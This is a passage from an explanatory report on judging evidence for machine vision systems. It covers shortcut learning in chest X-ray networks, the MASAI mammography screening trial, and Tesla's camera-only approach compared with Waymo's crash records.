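The network scored about 0.05 higher than the average of the four radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.084), but one of the four scored higher than the network. The result applies only to these radiologists on this test.

The scores also measure agreement rather than correctness. F1 is the same whichever of two readers is treated as the reference, so the table can be used to calculate the radiologists' average agreement with one another, which was only about 0.37. The network agreed with them more than they agreed among themselves. One would expect this if learning from thousands of radiologists' reports had averaged out their individual quirks, as with the network that learned from five labellers' votes. If the network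 made a mistake that radiologists commonly make, its score would go up.

The readers, like the network, also had only a front view and no patient history. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. A radiologist at work would normally have both a side view and the patient's history.

### The same design at other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

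| Source of training X-rays | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

When the researchers tested the network trained at both hospitals on each hospital's X-rays separately, it detected pneumonia about as well as the networks trained at one hospital. Its AUC was 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. It scored much higher than the other networks only when the researchers combined the two test sets.

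The reason was that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Of all the pneumonia X-rays from the two hospitals, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai, while 79.9% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai X-ray as more suspicious than every NIH one. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of those percentages:

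AUC = (0.915 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.857

When Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test set, it scored 0.861, higher than either network trained at a single hospital had scored on images from its own hospital.

A network could use this rule only if it could tell where an X-ray came from. The researchers trained one to do so, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. But most regions of a typical NIH X-ray were enough by themselves to identify the hospital, so cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem. The researchers suspected that slight differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images also gave the source away.

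To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on X-rays from those hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

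A hospital using such a network could get many more false alarms than in the original test. To catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained at both hospitals would have flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in its original test, but 77% of them in Indiana.

Training a network for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid this. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency-department X-rays from those taken on the wards without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

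Performance was clearly worse at a new hospital in three of the five comparisons, but the networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. The Indiana set contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the margins of error there are wide, and the three sources had labelled their X-rays by different methods. The evidence for the shortcut is stronger, because the researchers could strengthen or weaken the shortcut by changing the mix of patients.

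### Marks unrelated to COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups built training sets in a way that could cause the same problem. They took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such networks relied on features unrelated to the disease. The networks appeared accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals. According to a summary in *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these features included side markers, written annotations and the borders of the picture.

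DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing at another hospital may not be enough, because the same shortcut may work there too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It would do well at any hospital whose X-rays show patients already under treatment, but in an emergency department it would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

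Whether medical images contain shortcuts that a network can use depends on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to test whether features such as sharpness and contrast could separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others. These features separated the X-rays in COVIDx, a public set that computer scientists assembled, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals.

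Good data from a single institution can still go out of date. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 network on patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on other patients from the same set, but 0.67 on a second set from that institution that extended almost a year later. The two sets overlapped in time, so changes in the disease or its treatment are only one possible explanation for the drop.

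### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence in favour of machine vision in medicine comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast X-rays read in one of two ways. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, the usual practice. In the other, a network first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The radiologists could also see the network's assessment while they read.

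An early analysis covered the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the network's help and 5.1 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come from sending more healthy women for further tests.

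Later results strengthened the case for using AI in breast cancer screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do when they used AI.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening has improved. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These tend to be more aggressive, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes their rate as a key indicator of a programme's quality. If a new way of reading scans catches more of the dangerous cancers, that rate should fall.

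The group with the network had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers designed this part of the trial to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and it met that test. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with the network. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

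MASAI measured what happened to women in a working screening programme, which CheXNet's test could not do because it covered only answers about 420 stored images. The scans in MASAI included rare and poor-quality ones in the proportions that occur in practice. Random assignment made the two groups alike apart from the reading method, so the method is the likely cause of the difference in detection. The detection rate also reflected how the radiologists used the network, including any tendency to trust it too much or ignore it. The researchers could check the readings against later diagnoses instead of other doctors' opinions.

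The MASAI researchers measured the system in use, so the people running that programme don't have to rely on the assumption, made in the argument from design, that a test score carries over. But the researchers compared radiologists who had a network with radiologists who did not, rather than comparing the network itself with radiologists, so the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, which Hinton had suggested in his forecast.

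A trial also tests one version of a product in one setting. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The update looks like an improvement, but it would also change which women's scans get a second reader. A hospital that installs it relies partly on the trial and partly on the assumption that the new version works at least as well.

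General vision-language models have had less rigorous tests. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues published *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 difficult cases to be diagnosed from images. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later the group reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, ahead of the trainees but far behind the qualified radiologists. Models have improved since, so the ranking may no longer hold. But a model that outscored the qualified radiologists on these 50 cases would be in roughly the same position as CheXNet in 2017, with a high score on a small test and no record of use in a clinic.

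### Tesla's argument from human sight

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and follows a route but requires a person to watch the road and take over if necessary. It also runs a robotaxi service with related software. In 2021 Tesla stopped using radar and moved to cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, explained the decision in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*: "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets". He concluded that cameras and artificial networks were the only way to a general solution. Set out as premises, the argument is:

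1. People drive with eyes and a brain.
2. Cameras can do the work of the eyes, and a trained network can do the work of the brain.
3. Therefore a car with cameras and a trained network can drive as well as a person.

This argument applies the existence proof from the start of the report to driving. It gives good reason to believe that some system could drive as well as a person using only vision. It doesn't show that a particular car's vision is good enough, because that depends on the car's cameras and the weights its network learned.

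The argument also doesn't justify using only cameras. Human drivers show that lidar and radar are unnecessary for driving at the human level, but not that they are useless. People crash in fog and at dusk, and these limits of human sight are a reason to add other sensors if a carmaker wants to do better than people.

### How cameras differ from eyes

A person with normal eyesight can make out details about one-sixtieth of a degree across, but only near the centre of gaze. A camera spreads its pixels over the whole picture, so its sharpness depends on how wide a view it covers. A sensor 2,880 pixels wide has about 58 pixels per degree with a 50-degree lens, which is close to human sharpness, but only 24 with a 120-degree lens. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 200 metres away would span about eight pixels with the narrower lens and three with the wider one. Carmakers therefore combine narrow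 and wide cameras.

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene that a sensor can record at once. It matters at the mouth of a tunnel or when the sun is low. Many car cameras reach about a million to one by combining several exposures, though anything that moves between exposures can blur. The eye covers a smaller range at a given instant, but it adapts to a much larger one and adjusts separately to different parts of a scene. Neither is better in all conditions, since a driver leaving bright sunlight may need several seconds to see into a dark tunnel.

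Drivers can move to see better, while a car's cameras are fixed in place. A driver dazzled by the sun can squint, lower the visor or lean to one side. Drivers also sit well behind the windscreen, so a raindrop on it hides little from them, but a drop directly on a camera lens can blur much of the picture. However, the cameras can cover every direction at once, and they keep recording when a driver might be looking down at a phone.

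The larger uncertainty is about the network that interprets the camera images. The silhouette experiments suggest that a figure against a low sun could be hard for a network to recognize, but they tested other networks, so they don't show how well Tesla's would perform. People usually notice when they cannot see, and slow down. A camera-only car needs an equivalent response, because it has no other sensor to rely on when the cameras fail.

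### The case for cameras alone and for added sensors

Cameras are cheap, and roads are designed to be navigated by sight. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so every driverless car needs good vision even if it has lidar. Many human crashes come from drink, tiredness or distraction, so a camera system that never gets tired could crash less often than people even if it saw somewhat worse.

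Musk had a further objection to radar, which was that adding it made the signal noisier. An example with invented figures shows how this could happen and what a car gives up by removing radar. Suppose a camera system misses a stopped car 0.1% of the time in clear air and 20% of the time in thick fog, while radar misses it 2% of the time in both. If their misses are independent, then the chance that both miss is:

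Clear air: 0.1% × 2% = 0.002%

Fog: 20% × 2% = 0.4%

In fog, the cameras alone miss one car in five, while the cameras and the second sensor together miss one in 250. But if the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms, and sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it loses the added protection in fog. Engineers therefore need a way to judge which sensor to trust, and the same problem arises when a person and a network check each other.

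The example favours extra sensors because fog affects radar much less than cameras. A second camera beside the first would add little because it would fail in the same fog. Lidar and radar also measure distance directly, whereas a network has to infer it from pictures. Boshouwers, in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, lists these advantages for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars use cameras, lidar and radar.

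A car with more sensors can still respond incorrectly to what is in front of it. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software had caused them to drive into chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating FSD in October 2024, after a Tesla using it killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency moved the inquiry, which covers 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, the stage required before it can seek a recall. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reported that the agency had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to poor visibility and was examining six more.

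Tesla's cars have software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In many of these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software, but its own analysis indicated that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

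This is direct evidence against assuming that the system copes wherever a driver would, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. Nine crashes among millions of cars could be a high or a low rate, depending on how many miles people drove with FSD in such conditions, and human drivers crash in fog too. The count may also be too low, since the agency says, in an extract quoted by Jalopnik, that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

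The investigation was still active in July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site Electrek, the agency had demanded records related to an internal Tesla document whose title means roughly "radar saves us". The report adds that Musk once conceded in private that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but said no radar on the market was good enough. If so, his disagreement with the critics was partly about the equipment available in 2021.

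Hill and Parkinson described three more deaths in crashes where FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system, was reportedly switched on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, November 2026). The public versions of the federal records omit so much that outsiders have little basis for judging the software's role.

### Crash records of Waymo and Tesla

Waymo has by far the larger driverless record. According to its safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

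Waymo calculated the human rate from police records and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

A company has an interest in its own safety figures, so a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, is valuable. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed with the regulator from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless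 miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for people driving in the same places and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and the original reports.

Together these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in the conditions they have met. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than an attentive driver would set. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance. As in the earlier example of heavy snow, a low average crash rate in these places is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

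Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Its robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes between June 2025 and January 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that they had driven about 800,000 miles by then, or about 57,000 miles per crash. For most of that time an employee sat in the car to intervene, so the crash rate does not measure the software alone. In July 2026 Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

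| Record | Miles | Compared with | Result | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Drivers in the same areas, without freeways | 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo |
| Waymo, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Drivers in the same places and years | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to police | IIHS, using company reports and Waymo's mileage |
| Tesla in Austin, to January 2026 | About 800,000 (estimate) | No matched group | 14 crashes | Tesla's reports to the regulator, press estimate of mileage |
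| Tesla without supervision, to July 2026 | More than 380,000 | No matched group | No "notable" incident | Tesla |

Neither Tesla figure is strong evidence. At the IIHS rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, an average human driver would expect 1.5 crashes in 380,000 miles and would have none about 21% of the time. A system no better than a person could therefore plausibly have a perfect record over that distance. The word "notable" may also exclude minor crashes.

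The Austin count looks bad for Tesla, but the usual comparison with human drivers is unfair. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) compares an earlier Tesla figure with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, which is roughly total crashes divided by total miles driven. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate at which individual cars crash is higher. Waymo calculates from national data that human drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, or about one for every 300,000 miles. Robotaxi records count each of the company's own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the human rate for crashed vehicles.

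Driverless companies also have to report minor collisions that most people would never report to the police. The IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of the crashes they examined were serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14, about three would remain, or roughly 3.9 per million miles, close to the study's human rate. This is only an illustration, because the reporting rules became less strict in 2025 and the employees on board presumably prevented some crashes. But it shows that Tesla's crash rate can look several times worse than the human rate or about equal to it, depending on which crashes are counted. Tesla could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its mileage and fuller descriptions of its crashes. According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that discloses its driverless mileage.

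Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its safety studies, reports that Teslas using supervised FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as automatic braking. Compared with Teslas without those features, the reduction was 71% to 90%, so the choice of baseline matters here too. Because these figures measure the driver and the system together, they can be accurate and still reveal little about the system alone. Drivers can take over before a crash and may switch the system off in weather they distrust.

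The mix of roads also affects Tesla's averages. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) notes that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's reports within a year. City streets are harder than motorways, so an average over all roads could worsen even if the software had not changed.

Waymo's better-documented record does not prove that lidar and radar are necessary, because its fleet also differs from camera-only fleets in software, maps, cities and years of testing, and any of these could explain a difference in crashes. A fairer test would compare the same car on the same roads with its extra sensors on and off, and score its performance in fog and low sun separately from clear weather.
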